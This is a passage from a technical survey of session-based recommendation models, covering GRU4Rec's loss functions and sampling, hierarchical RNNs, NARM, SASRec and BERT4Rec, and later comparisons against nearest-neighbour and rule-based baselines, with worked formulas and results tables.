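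Cross-entropy did as well as the other losses in the small network, but Hidasi and colleagues advised against it because training usually broke down. Only 10 of 100 randomly chosen settings gave a numerically stable network on the shop log. Training failed when the computer rounded a tiny probability for the true item to zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A correction in December 2016 fixed this by adding a very small number to each probability.

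### A two-sentence verdict on the LSTM

Hidasi and colleagues also "briefly experimented" with other recurrent units and reported that both the LSTM and the plain unit performed worse than the GRU. They gave no scores, network sizes or settings, and did not say whether they tuned the alternatives as thoroughly as the GRU, for which they tried 100 random settings for each loss and dataset. They repeated the finding on a 2016 conference poster, again without numbers.

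GRU4Rec's training method may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. The LSTM's memory cell helps preserve error signals over many steps, but here they travelled only one. Even so, Tan, Xu and Liu (2016), in *Improved Recurrent Neural Networks for Session-based Recommendations*, cite the remark as their reason for choosing the GRU and did not test the LSTM. Controlled comparisons from 2022 onwards are a better guide to how the two compare.

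### More training examples from the same clicks

Tan and colleagues wanted a network that predicts well at any point in a session. They went back to the older method of training on each prefix separately, which turned the log's 8 million sessions into 23.7 million training sequences. They also deleted a quarter of the clicks at random, choosing different ones in each pass through the data. If the sequence is "shoe A, shoe B, socks, shoe B" and the click to predict is the bottle, one pass might drop the socks and another might drop shoe A. Some clicks are accidents, and a network trained this way should depend less on any single one.

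Tan and colleagues also dealt with shifts in a shop's products and its visitors' interests. Old sessions can mislead a model that predicts tomorrow's clicks, but throwing them away wastes data, so they first trained on the whole log and then continued on only the most recent part. With 100 units, their model reached a recall of 0.713, against the earlier best of 0.632 with 1,000 units, and an MRR of 0.309, against 0.269.

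It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the extra sequences. Tan and colleagues also propagated errors back through up to 19 clicks, used item embeddings, and trained with cross-entropy over the whole catalogue, so each true item competed with every other item instead of a few dozen. They did not report a version that changed only one of these.

Two of their other ideas were less successful. The first gave a second network the clicks that came after the one to be predicted and used its forecasts as additional training targets. This helped a little when data was scarce but took extremely long to train. The second had the network predict the next item's embedding instead of scoring every item, which cut prediction time by about 40% but lowered recall to 0.668.

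### Why extra negatives stopped the learning

With GRU4Rec's sampling method, the number of negatives depends on the batch size. Hidasi and Karatzoglou (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Top-k Gains for Session-based Recommendations*, found that batches of 30 to 100 gave the most accurate models, so each true item is compared with fewer than 100 negatives from a catalogue of tens or hundreds of thousands of items. Most of those negatives already score well below the true item, so the network learns little from them.

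To fix this, they drew extra negatives, often 2,048, and shared them among all the sessions in a batch. They drew each item with a probability proportional to $n^\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of times it appears in the log. If one item has 10,000 clicks and another has 100, the first is 100 times as likely to be drawn when $\alpha = 1$, ten times as likely when $\alpha = 0.5$, and equally likely when $\alpha = 0$. The additional scores add little time because a graphics processor computes them in parallel. On data from a classified adverts site, training took 7 to 8 minutes with 2,048 extra negatives and 6 to 7 without them.

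With TOP1, accuracy rose slightly with a few extra negatives and then fell as their number grew. The reason is in the gradient, the quantity that tells training how far to move a score. For BPR, which has the same fault, the gradient on the true item's score is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{BPR}}}{\partial r_i} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(1 - \sigma(r_i - r_j)\right)$$

A negative adds nearly 1 to the sum if it scores far above the true item and nearly 0 if it scores far below it. But every negative adds 1 to $N$, so easy negatives reduce the weight of the hard ones.

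Suppose the true item scores 2, one negative scores 3 and 99 others score −4. The hard negative contributes $1 - \sigma(-1) = 0.731$, and each easy one contributes $1 - \sigma(6) = 0.0025$. The size of the gradient is

$$\frac{0.731 + 99 \times 0.0025}{100} \approx 0.01$$

Without the easy negatives it would have been 0.73. The true item still ranks second, but training has almost stopped raising its score. Dropping the division by $N$ would not help, because it would make the steps $N$ times as large and training unstable.

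TOP1's gradient also shrinks when a negative scores far *above* the true item, so some of the worst ranking errors produce only small corrections. This can happen early in training, when a rare item competes with a very popular one.

### Deriving BPR-max

Hidasi and Karatzoglou's solution was to compare the true item with the highest-scoring negative. If it beats that one, it beats them all. Training cannot use a hard maximum directly because the maximum is not a smooth function of the scores, so they worked with probabilities. Any of the negatives could be the highest, and adding up the cases gives

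$$P(r_i > r_{\max}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} P(r_i > r_j \mid r_j = r_{\max})\, P(r_j = r_{\max})$$

They replaced the first factor with $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, as in BPR. For the second they used $s_j$, the softmax of the negatives' scores with the true item left out, which gives most of the weight to the highest scores. The negative logarithm of the sum is the BPR-max loss:

$$L_{\text{BPR-max}} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

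Its gradient on the true item's score is again an average of the BPR terms, but a weighted one, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{BPR-max}}}{\partial r_i} = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \left(1 - \sigma(r_i - r_j)\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{s_j\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k\,\sigma(r_i - r_k)}$$

In the example, the softmax gives the negative with score 3 a share of 0.917 and the other 99 together 0.083. Multiplying each share by $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The gradient is therefore about $0.75 \times 0.731 + 0.25 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.55$, more than 50 times as large as under BPR.

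Easy negatives can still dilute the BPR-max gradient. Increasing the number of negatives at −4 from 99 to 999 gives them almost half the total softmax weight and reduces the gradient to 0.17, compared with 0.003 under BPR.

The final version of the loss adds a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j s_j r_j^2$, that keeps the negatives' scores near zero, as in TOP1, and affects the highest scores most. Applying the same softmax weights to TOP1 gives TOP1-max, which handles easy negatives but still has TOP1's weakness when a negative scores far above the target.

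On the shop log, with 100 units throughout, Hidasi and Karatzoglou obtained these results:

| Loss | Extra negatives | Recall@20 | MRR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP1 (original GRU4Rec) | No | 0.585 | 0.231 |
| TOP1 | Yes | 0.612 | 0.237 |
| Cross-entropy, corrected | No | 0.578 | 0.238 |
| Cross-entropy, corrected | Yes | 0.721 | 0.314 |
| TOP1-max | Yes | 0.709 | 0.305 |
| BPR-max | Yes | 0.721 | 0.317 |

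BPR-max raised recall by 23% over the original, but cross-entropy reached about the same recall once it had the extra negatives. Across four datasets, BPR-max was 2 to 6% better than cross-entropy on two and about equal on the others. Most of the improvement on the shop log therefore came from using many negatives with a loss that can learn from them, as both BPR-max and cross-entropy can.

Tan and colleagues' 0.713 is close behind, although Hidasi and Karatzoglou read a lower figure, about 0.685, from Tan's chart for a network trained on the full log. They also note that the two approaches could be combined.

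Hidasi still maintains the official *GRU4Rec* code, where he advises using only the cross-entropy or BPR-max loss. With his later settings, which use cross-entropy, the model reaches a recall of 0.728 on the same click data.

### A test on a working video site

Offline scores measure how well a model reproduces a log, not whether people respond to its recommendations. Hidasi and Karatzoglou tested GRU4Rec with live users for two and a half months on a video site that automatically plays the next recommended video. One group got recommendations from the site's existing, carefully tuned system, a second got the videos GRU4Rec ranked most likely to come next, and a third got a sequence of videos that GRU4Rec generated by greedy decoding.

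GRU4Rec increased watch time and videos played per recommendation request by about 5% each, and clicks per request by about 4%. The generated sequences did better on watch time and plays, which suits automatic playback and episodes of a series. The lists of likely next videos did better on clicks.

These gains are much smaller than the 23% rise in recall, but the two are not comparable because the live test measured GRU4Rec against the site's mature system, while the offline test measured it against its own earlier version. The site's system is also undisclosed, so outsiders cannot judge how strong a baseline it was.

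The differences also shrank over time. All three systems trained on data from all the users, so the existing system could learn from the viewing that GRU4Rec's recommendations had produced. Hidasi reports that the existing system began to recommend good but little-known videos that GRU4Rec had found first. GRU4Rec kept some of its lead because the site was always adding new videos. This feedback loop makes it hard to tell how each system would have done alone.

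### Carrying a state from one visit to the next

GRU4Rec starts every session from zero, which is the only option for an anonymous visitor but wastes information about one who has logged in. Quadrana, Hidasi and colleagues (2017), in *Personalizing Session-based Recommendations with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a second GRU that works across sessions, much as Sordoni and colleagues had done for search queries. The first GRU reads clicks as before. When session $m$ ends, the second takes the first one's final state $s_m$ and updates a summary $c_m$ of the user:

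$$c_m = \text{GRU}_{\text{user}}(s_m, c_{m-1})$$

The summary then sets the starting state of the next session:

$$s_{m+1,0} = \tanh(W c_m + b)$$

Two people who open the same running shoe's page can now get different recommendations from the first click. A variant also feeds $c_m$ into the first GRU at every click of the new session.

Training requires batches arranged by user. Each slot in the batch processes one user's sessions in order, and the program resets both states only when the slot moves on to another user. This also reduces the chance that an item a user likes becomes a negative for that user, which can happen in GRU4Rec because two slots in a batch may hold sessions of the same user.

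Quadrana, Hidasi and colleagues tested the model on the XING job data and on a video site, keeping only people with at least five sessions. They held out each person's last session for testing and trained on the rest. The figures below are Recall@5, and the networks have 500 units per GRU.

| Method | Job adverts | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Item-to-item co-occurrence | 0.070 | 0.419 |
| The user's own most frequent items | 0.133 | 0.389 |
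| GRU, each session separate | 0.132 | 0.555 |
| GRU, all of a user's sessions joined into one | 0.147 | 0.558 |
| Hierarchical, summary sets the starting state | 0.147 | 0.595 |
| Hierarchical, summary also enters at every click | 0.148 | 0.519 |

On the job data, the user's own history mattered more than the hierarchy. People often return to the same adverts, so listing each person's most frequent ones did as well as a GRU without that history, and joining the sessions together came within 1% of the best hierarchical model. On videos, using the summary to set the starting state improved recall by 7% over separate sessions. Entering the summary at every click gave worse results than using no summary, perhaps because someone who usually watches extreme sports may spend one evening on film trailers, and repeated input about their usual taste then makes the predictions worse.

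The summary helped most at the start of a video session, when the network has little other information. Over the first two events, it improved recall by up to 10% and MRR by up to 25%. The recall advantage then narrowed as the network saw more of the session.

The gain was bigger on a larger video dataset, with 810,000 users before filtering, where the hierarchical model scored 0.436, compared with 0.342 for separate sessions. But Quadrana, Hidasi and colleagues could use only 100 units per GRU there, and they ran each model once with settings carried over from the smaller dataset. In the smaller video test, the gap between the two approaches was also wider with 100 units (17%) than with 500 (7%), so part of the gain may reflect how little a small network can learn without the summary.

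## Attention replaces recurrence, 2017 to 2019

GRU4Rec and the recurrent models that followed it condense everything a visitor has done into one hidden state. In the running example, the state after the fifth click must represent two running shoes, a pair of socks and a water bottle, and the click on the bottle has just overwritten some of the earlier information. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers first gave recurrent networks direct access to earlier clicks, then removed the recurrence.

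The idea of attention came from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio kept the encoder's state at every input word instead of only the last one. Before each output word, a small network scores how well each stored state matches the decoder's current state. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the decoder receives a new weighted sum of the stored states. Trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the model had a BLEU score of 26.8 with attention and 17.8 without it. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the model with attention scored 21.5.

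### NARM adds attention to a GRU

NARM was the first widely used session model with attention. In *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation*, Li, Ren and colleagues describe a shopper who compares several shirts and accidentally clicks a pair of suit trousers. A network that follows only the sequence of clicks may start recommending trousers, so the researchers wanted NARM to represent the shopper's main purpose as well.

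NARM reads the session with a GRU of 100 units and keeps every state $h_1, \dots, h_t$. It then builds two summaries. The "global" one is simply the latest state. The "local" one, meant to capture the purpose, is a weighted sum of all the states so far:

$$c_t^{g} = h_t, \qquad c_t^{l} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\, h_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = v^{\top} \sigma(A_1 h_t + A_2 h_j)$$

Training adjusts $v$, $A_1$ and $A_2$. The weight $\alpha_{tj}$ depends on how the state at click $j$ compares with the latest state, so an accidental click can receive a small weight wherever it falls in the session. Unlike the translation model, NARM does not pass these weights through a softmax, so they need not add up to 1.

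The two summaries, joined end to end, form a session vector $c_t$ of 200 numbers. A bilinear decoder then scores each item $i$:

$$S_i = \text{emb}_i^{\top} B\, c_t$$

Here $\text{emb}_i$ is the item's 50-dimensional embedding and $B$ is a 50 by 200 weight matrix. A conventional output layer would learn 200 separate weights for every item, about 8.6 million for a catalogue of 43,097. This layer adds only the 10,000 weights in $B$, because it reuses the embeddings the network already uses to read the clicks. Training uses cross-entropy over the whole catalogue and treats each prefix of a session as a separate example.

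Li and colleagues tested NARM on two logs of shop clicks. Hidasi and colleagues had tested GRU4Rec on the first, Yoochoose, which comes from the RecSys Challenge 2015. Tan and colleagues had found that training on its older sessions slightly hurt accuracy, so Li's team used only the most recent 1/64 or 1/4 of the training sequences. The second, Diginetica, comes from a 2016 competition and has 204,771 sessions. The figures are Recall@20.

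| Method | Yoochoose 1/64 | Yoochoose 1/4 | Diginetica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-to-item co-occurrence | 0.516 | 0.523 | 0.284 |
| GRU4Rec, 2015 version | 0.606 | 0.595 | 0.438 |
| Tan and colleagues' improved GRU | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.580 |
| NARM | 0.683 | 0.697 | 0.626 |

NARM improved on Tan's network by 8% on Diginetica and by less than 1% on Yoochoose. The pattern was the same for MRR@20, with 0.274 against 0.249 on Diginetica and nearly equal values on Yoochoose. Li and colleagues attributed the difference largely to the Yoochoose test data, where they had left in clicks on items that never occurred in the training data and that no model could have predicted. But such clicks lower every model's score by roughly the same proportion, so they should not have erased an 8% lead.

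Most of NARM's lead over Tan's network on Diginetica seems to come from its bilinear decoder. With a conventional output layer, NARM scored 0.578, no better than Tan's network. With the bilinear decoder and only the global summary, without attention, it scored 0.619. Adding attention raised this to 0.626. On Yoochoose the decoder added less than 0.01, perhaps because a shared matrix helps most when data on each item is scarce. Diginetica has about 23 clicks per item, against 33 and 281 in the two Yoochoose samples.

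The Diginetica results by session length support the same conclusion. The table adds up the published counts of test cases where the next item was in the model's top 20.

| Clicks seen so far | Tan's network | NARM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,747 | 9,358 | 7.0% |
| 2 to 3 | 11,524 | 12,383 | 7.5% |
| 4 to 10 | 12,766 | 13,879 | 8.7% |
| 11 to 19 | 2,071 | 2,293 | 10.7% |

NARM was already 7% ahead after one click, even though attention then has only one state to weigh. Its lead grows in longer sessions, as expected if attention picks out the clicks that matter. Li and colleagues also find that the lead shrinks after 17 clicks, which they attribute to aimless browsing, but the models made fewer than 100 correct predictions at each of these longer session lengths.

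*Modeling User Session and Intent with an Attention-based Encoder-Decoder Architecture* (Loyola, Liu and Hirate, 2017) also applied attention to sessions.

### Self-attention

NARM still needs a GRU to produce the states it weighs, and the GRU must read the clicks one after another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent network from translation. Its model, the Transformer, uses self-attention, which computes each word's new vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of the words in the same sequence. On English-to-French translation, the Transformer scored 41.8 BLEU, against 41.3 for the best earlier ensemble, with about a fiftieth of the training computation.

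The network multiplies each item's vector by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one item's query with another item's key measures how relevant the second is to the first. The softmax turns these relevance scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. For a whole sequence, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, each vector having $d$ entries, this is

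$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Suppose the visitor has clicked shoe A, shoe B and the socks, and the network is computing the new vector for the socks. The relevance scores might be 2 for shoe B, 1 for shoe A and 0 for the socks themselves.

| Past item | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| shoe B | 2 | 0.67 | (1.0, 0.2) |
| shoe A | 1 | 0.24 | (0.8, 0.0) |
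| socks | 0 | 0.09 | (0.1, 0.9) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.87, 0.21), close to the value of shoe B. The most recent click, on the socks, contributes least. A GRU can achieve this only if its gates blocked the socks when it processed them.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with a typical size of 1, a dot product over 50 entries has a typical size of about 7. Scores of 14, 7 and 0 would give the first item 99.9% of the weight, and the softmax would then pass back almost no error signal. Because queries and keys come from different matrices, a camera can score high for a memory card's query without the memory card scoring high for the camera's query.

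Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head had its own matrices and used shorter vectors, so it could weigh the words differently from the others.

### Position embeddings and the causal mask

A weighted sum comes out the same whatever the order of its terms. If the visitor had clicked shoe B before shoe A, the new vector for the socks would be identical. Transformers therefore add a position embedding to each item's embedding before the first layer. In SASRec, the item at position $t$ enters the network as

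$$\hat E_t = M_{s_t} + P_t$$

where $M_{s_t}$ is the row for the item and $P_t$ is a row for the position. One referee at ICDM (2018), the data-mining conference that accepted SASRec, could not see how this differed from using $M$ alone, since training adjusts both tables. The difference is that $M$ has one row per item and $P$ has one row per place. Shoe B gets the same row of $M$ both times it appears in the example, but two different rows of $P$.

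Vaswani and colleagues used fixed patterns of sines and cosines as position embeddings and found that learned ones worked almost equally well. Kang and McAuley found that the fixed ones did worse in SASRec, their recommendation model. A learned table has one row per position, so the model can read only as many actions as the table has rows. SASRec kept the latest 200 actions for the film dataset and the latest 50 for the others.

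Training on shifted sequences creates a second difficulty. At position 2 the network has to predict the socks, which are also in its input at position 3, so unrestricted self-attention could copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this by replacing the score of every later position with $-\infty$ before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of zero. If the three scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the third item comes later, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

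### SASRec

Vaswani's Transformer has an encoder and a decoder with six layers each. SASRec, which Kang and McAuley published in 2018, has a single stack of two blocks and no second network to generate a sequence. Some researchers call this stack a Transformer decoder because its causal mask comes from the original Transformer's decoder. In SASRec, however, the stack acts as an encoder, turning the user's history into the vector $F_t$ that the model uses to score every item.

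Each block applies self-attention and then a small feed-forward network, which treats each position separately:

$$F_t = \text{ReLU}(S_t W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2$$

$S_t$ is the output of self-attention at position $t$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second block repeats both steps on the output of the first. Each step also adds its input back to its output. This preserves the embedding of the latest item, which is often the best predictor of the next one, through to the last layer. On Amazon beauty products, removing these residual connections cut NDCG@10 from 0.314 to 0.259.

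Kang and McAuley also varied the number of attention blocks. With none, the model uses only the latest item and is in effect a Markov chain with a factorised transition table. On the film ratings of MovieLens-1M, NDCG@10 was 0.483 with no blocks, 0.565 with one, 0.591 with two and 0.593 with three. The earlier history therefore helped considerably on this dataset, and two blocks were enough to get nearly all of the gain.

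The loss is binary cross-entropy with one negative per position. If $o_t$ is the true next item and $j$ is a random item that the user has never acted on, each position contributes

$$-\log \sigma(r_{o_t,t}) - \log\left(1 - \sigma(r_{j,t})\right)$$

A true item with a score of 2 and a negative with a score of 0 give a loss of 0.13 + 0.69 = 0.82. If the negative has a score of −3 instead, its part of the loss falls to 0.05. Most items drawn at random from a catalogue of tens of thousands are easy to tell apart from the true item, so training on them changes the network little, as in GRU4Rec. SASRec draws new negatives in every pass through the data.

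Kang and McAuley tested the model on product reviews from Amazon, game reviews from the Steam store and film ratings, counting each review or rating as an action. They held out each user's last action and ranked it against 100 random items. A second ICDM referee objected to this shortcut because scoring the whole catalogue takes a single matrix multiplication. The figures below are Recall@10 scores.

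| Dataset | Actions per user | Best non-neural method | GRU4Rec, 2015 | GRU4Rec, 2018 | SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 7.6 | 0.461 | 0.213 | 0.395 | 0.485 |
| Amazon Games | 9.3 | 0.684 | 0.294 | 0.660 | 0.741 |
| Steam | 11.0 | 0.773 | 0.419 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| MovieLens-1M | 163.5 | 0.760 | 0.558 | 0.750 | 0.825 |

SASRec beat the strongest competitor by an average of 6.9% in Recall@10 and 9.6% in NDCG@10 across the four datasets. Kang and McAuley attribute this to attention weights that adapt to the data. The average weights were concentrated on recent items for beauty products, where histories are short, and reached further back for films.

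Two features of the comparison make it hard to say how much of the lead came from self-attention. First, the 2015 GRU4Rec did worse than a popularity list on three of the datasets, scoring 0.213 against 0.400 on beauty products. Kang and McAuley searched over vector sizes up to 50 and otherwise kept settings that GRU4Rec's developers had recommended for click sessions. But they fed in each user's whole review history as one session, and a recurrent network tuned for such data might have done much better. Second, the comparison left out NARM and every other attention model, as ICDM's referees pointed out, so it could not separate the effect of adding attention from that of dropping recurrence.

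In August 2018, the month SASRec appeared online, *Next Item Recommendation with Self-Attention* (Zhang, Tay and colleagues, 2018) described another recommender that uses self-attention to weigh the items in a user's history.

### BERT4Rec

The causal mask lets the vector for each past item draw only on the items before it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued in *BERT4Rec* that this is too rigid for shopping, where the order of several clicks may be close to accidental. Their model, developed at the Chinese company Alibaba, drops the mask, so every position can draw on items to its left and right. The design follows BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words.

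Without the mask, training on shifted sequences would fail, since each answer is visible in the input. BERT4Rec instead replaces a random share $\rho$ of the items with a placeholder and learns to restore them. From the example it might receive shoe A, a placeholder, another placeholder, shoe B and the bottle, and have to predict shoe B and the socks. Its loss is the average cross-entropy over the hidden items:

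$$L = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{m \in H} -\log P(v_m \mid \text{the sequence with the items in } H \text{ hidden})$$

$H$ is the set of hidden positions, $v_m$ is the true item at position $m$, and $P$ is a softmax over the whole catalogue.

SASRec trains on one set of shifted targets per sequence, whereas BERT4Rec can hide a different selection of items in every pass. Hiding two of five items allows 10 combinations, and hiding ten of fifty allows about 10 billion. Sun and colleagues regard this variety as an advantage, though all the combinations come from the same recorded actions. The best share to hide depended on the length of the histories. It was 0.6 for beauty products, or about 5 items per person, and 0.2 for films, where 0.6 would have meant hiding 98 items per person.

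BERT4Rec is trained to restore hidden items from the items on both sides, but a shop needs to predict the next action. To do this, the model adds a placeholder after the latest item and predicts the item that belongs there. No items follow the placeholder, so the two-sided design can help only by improving the vectors of the earlier items. To narrow the gap between training and use, Sun and colleagues also trained the model on sequences in which only the last item was hidden.

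They still ranked the true item against 100 others. Each cell below lists Recall@10, then NDCG@10.

| Dataset | GRU4Rec, 2018 | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 0.265 / 0.145 | 0.265 / 0.163 | 0.303 / 0.186 |
| Steam | 0.359 / 0.205 | 0.378 / 0.215 | 0.401 / 0.226 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.635 / 0.406 | 0.663 / 0.437 | 0.697 / 0.482 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.652 / 0.409 | 0.714 / 0.467 | 0.747 / 0.534 |

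On average, BERT4Rec beat the strongest competitor by 7.2% in Recall@10 and 11.0% in NDCG@10. The absolute scores are not comparable with Kang and McAuley's. On MovieLens-1M, with the same 6,040 users and 3,416 films, SASRec scored 0.825 in their paper but 0.663 here, and the popularity list scored 0.433 there but 0.136 here. The scores are lower probably mainly because Sun and colleagues drew the 100 competing items in proportion to their popularity, which makes them harder to outrank.

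To find the source of the gain, Sun and colleagues trained a version of BERT4Rec that hides only one item at a time. On MovieLens-1M, NDCG@10 was 0.437 for SASRec, 0.470 for the one-item version and 0.482 for the full BERT4Rec model. They attribute the first increase to reading in both directions and the second to hiding several items. But the one-item version also uses a different loss, which compares the true item with the whole catalogue, while SASRec's loss uses one random negative. Extra negatives alone had already improved GRU4Rec considerably when it was trained with cross-entropy. A fair test of reading direction would have given both models the same loss. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) later found that BERT4Rec's lead over SASRec varies from paper to paper and depends on long enough training.

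The two designs also differ in how much they need position embeddings. Without them, SASRec's NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M fell only from 0.591 to 0.577, and on beauty products it rose slightly. BERT4Rec's fell from 0.476 to 0.216 on MovieLens-1M. Sun and colleagues explain that placeholders are identical apart from their positions, so without position embeddings the network has to predict several different items from the same vector. SASRec avoids this problem because its causal mask gives each position a different set of items to use.

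### The costs of recurrence and attention

A recurrent layer has to finish one step before it can start the next. A self-attention layer computes all positions at once, but it compares every position with every other. Vaswani and colleagues express the work per layer as $n \cdot d^2$ for recurrence and $n^2 \cdot d$ for self-attention, where $n$ is the length of the sequence and $d$ the size of the vectors. With vectors of 50 numbers, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give:

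| Length of history | Recurrence, operations | Recurrence, steps in order | Self-attention, operations | Self-attention, steps in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,500 | 5 | 1,250 | 1 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 50 | 125,000 | 1 |
| 200 | 500,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,000 | 50,000,000 | 1 |

For a sequence of 200 actions, self-attention needs four times as many operations as a recurrent network, but it can still finish sooner because a graphics processor runs thousands of them at once. On MovieLens-1M, Kang and McAuley measured 1.7 seconds per pass through the training data for SASRec and 30.7 seconds for the 2018 version of GRU4Rec. SASRec reached its best accuracy in about 350 seconds.

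Training time still grows with the length of the history. When Kang and McAuley limited SASRec to 50 actions, training took 101 seconds and NDCG@10 was 0.557. With 200 actions, training took 341 seconds and NDCG@10 rose to 0.587, and with 500 it took 1,406 seconds and NDCG@10 rose to 0.596. A limit of 600 took 1,895 seconds and brought no further gain, unsurprisingly, since a limit of 500 already covered 99.8% of the recorded actions. Longer histories can also reduce accuracy slightly. On beauty products, Sun and colleagues got their best results from the latest 20 items, and raising the limit from 10 to 50 cut training speed from 5,504 to 1,441 sequences per second.

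Recurrent models can update predictions without rereading a user's history, an advantage that training times don't measure. A GRU with 100 units needs only its 100-number state and the new click, however long the session has lasted, so a shop can discard the earlier clicks. SASRec and BERT4Rec must reread the stored list of past items. This takes little computation for a session of five clicks, but a music or video service may hold thousands of actions for each user. Kang and McAuley acknowledged that SASRec could not scale to very long sequences, and suggested limiting attention to recent actions or cutting long histories into shorter segments.

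## Simple baselines and faulty tests put the gains in doubt, 2017 to 2023

GRU4Rec, NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec each beat their baselines, but their developers had chosen those baselines and designed the tests. From 2017, other researchers, and later GRU4Rec's own developer, repeated such comparisons with stronger baselines or stricter tests. Some gains shrank, and the models' ranking changed in several tests.

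### Nearest neighbours over whole sessions

The strongest baseline in GRU4Rec's first test, item-to-item co-occurrence, used only the visitor's latest click. In *When Recurrent Neural Networks meet the Neighborhood for Session-Based Recommendation*, Jannach and Ludewig (2017) compared GRU4Rec with a method that uses every click in the current session. This method has no weights to train, and it recommends items from past sessions that resemble the current one.

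The method treats a session as a set of items. The similarity of two sessions is the number of items they share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. The running example has four different items: shoe A, shoe B, socks and bottle. Suppose three past sessions overlap with it:

| Past session | Shared items | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| shoe B, socks, shoelaces | 2 | 2/√(4 × 3) = 0.58 |
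| shoe A, shoe B, bottle, shoelaces, cap | 3 | 3/√(4 × 5) = 0.67 |
| bottle, tent | 1 | 1/√(4 × 2) = 0.35 |

An item's score is the sum of the similarities of the sessions that contain it. The shoelaces score 0.58 + 0.67 = 1.25, the cap 0.67 and the tent 0.35, so the shoelaces rank first among the items the visitor has not yet seen. Comparing a visitor with millions of sessions after every click would be too slow, so the program looks up the sessions that share at least one item with the current one, takes the 1,000 most recent of these and keeps the 500 most similar.

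Jannach and Ludewig ran the official GRU4Rec code with 1,000 units. The table shows Recall@20 against the version trained with the TOP1 loss.

| Test | Nearest neighbours | GRU4Rec |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 shop log, original test day | 0.641 | 0.623 |
| 2015 shop log, average of five test days | 0.621 | 0.587 |
| 2015 shop log, predicting the purchased item | 0.758 | 0.542 |
| Tmall (Chinese online shop) | 0.370 | 0.223 |
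| Last.fm (music) | 0.078 | 0.121 |
| Art of the Mix (playlists) | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| 8tracks (playlists) | 0.050 | 0.019 |

On the original test day the two methods were close. GRU4Rec trained with BPR reached a recall of 0.636, and the TOP1 version had the better MRR, 0.268 against 0.250. The wide gaps on the other logs are weaker evidence than they appear. GRU4Rec took so long to train that Jannach and Ludewig tuned it only with 100 units, and on Tmall and the playlists it needed more memory than their graphics card had.

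A weighted sum of the two methods' scores did better than either method alone, with a recall of 0.691 on the original test day. The network had evidently learned something the neighbour method misses, most likely the order of the clicks. The network took about 8 hours to train on a graphics card, while the neighbour method took 90 seconds to build its index.

By then Hidasi and Karatzoglou had given GRU4Rec stronger loss functions, which was a fair reply to the 2017 result. Ludewig and Jannach therefore tested the improved network in *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* (2018). They also refined the neighbour method to give recent clicks more weight when measuring similarity.

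Their comparison included an even simpler method, sequential rules, which only counts. Whenever one item follows another in a session, the pair gets one point divided by the number of steps between them. In the session "shoe A, socks, bottle", "shoe A, socks" gets 1 and "shoe A, bottle" gets 0.5. To recommend items, the method ranks those that have followed the latest click by their total points.

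Ludewig and Jannach split each log into five periods and averaged the results. The table covers seven of their nine logs, and each cell lists Recall@20, then MRR@20.

| Log | Neighbours, recent clicks weighted | Sequential rules | GRU4Rec, 2018 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 shop log | 0.653 / 0.283 | 0.653 / 0.304 | 0.683 / 0.308 |
| Tmall | 0.373 / 0.179 | 0.242 / 0.128 | 0.277 / 0.129 |
| RetailRocket (online shop) | 0.573 / 0.338 | 0.419 / 0.245 | 0.480 / 0.243 |
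| Zalando | 0.521 / 0.233 | 0.483 / 0.304 | 0.468 / 0.267 |
| 30Music (listening) | 0.382 / 0.110 | 0.332 / 0.238 | 0.326 / 0.226 |
| Nowplaying (tweets about music) | 0.255 / 0.078 | 0.203 / 0.105 | 0.197 / 0.102 |
| Sport1 (sports news) | 0.776 / 0.224 | 0.672 / 0.223 | 0.568 / 0.220 |

With the new losses, GRU4Rec led on the shop log, where its developers had always tested it. The neighbour method had higher recall on the other six logs, but it often ranked the true item lower within the top 20, so its MRR was lower than GRU4Rec's on Zalando and the two music logs. Sequential rules, a table of counts that uses one click, had an MRR higher than GRU4Rec's or within 0.004 of it on all seven logs.

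Ludewig and Jannach may have held the network back by limiting it to 100 units and training it on short periods, with only 25 days of data for RetailRocket. Hidasi and Czapp (2023) measured the effect of a short training period in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*. GRU4Rec beat the weighted neighbour method by 8.9% in Recall@20 when trained on a full log, but was 25.1% worse when trained on only the last 14 days. Hidasi and Czapp argue that neighbour methods mostly memorise recent behaviour, while a network needs more data before it can generalise.

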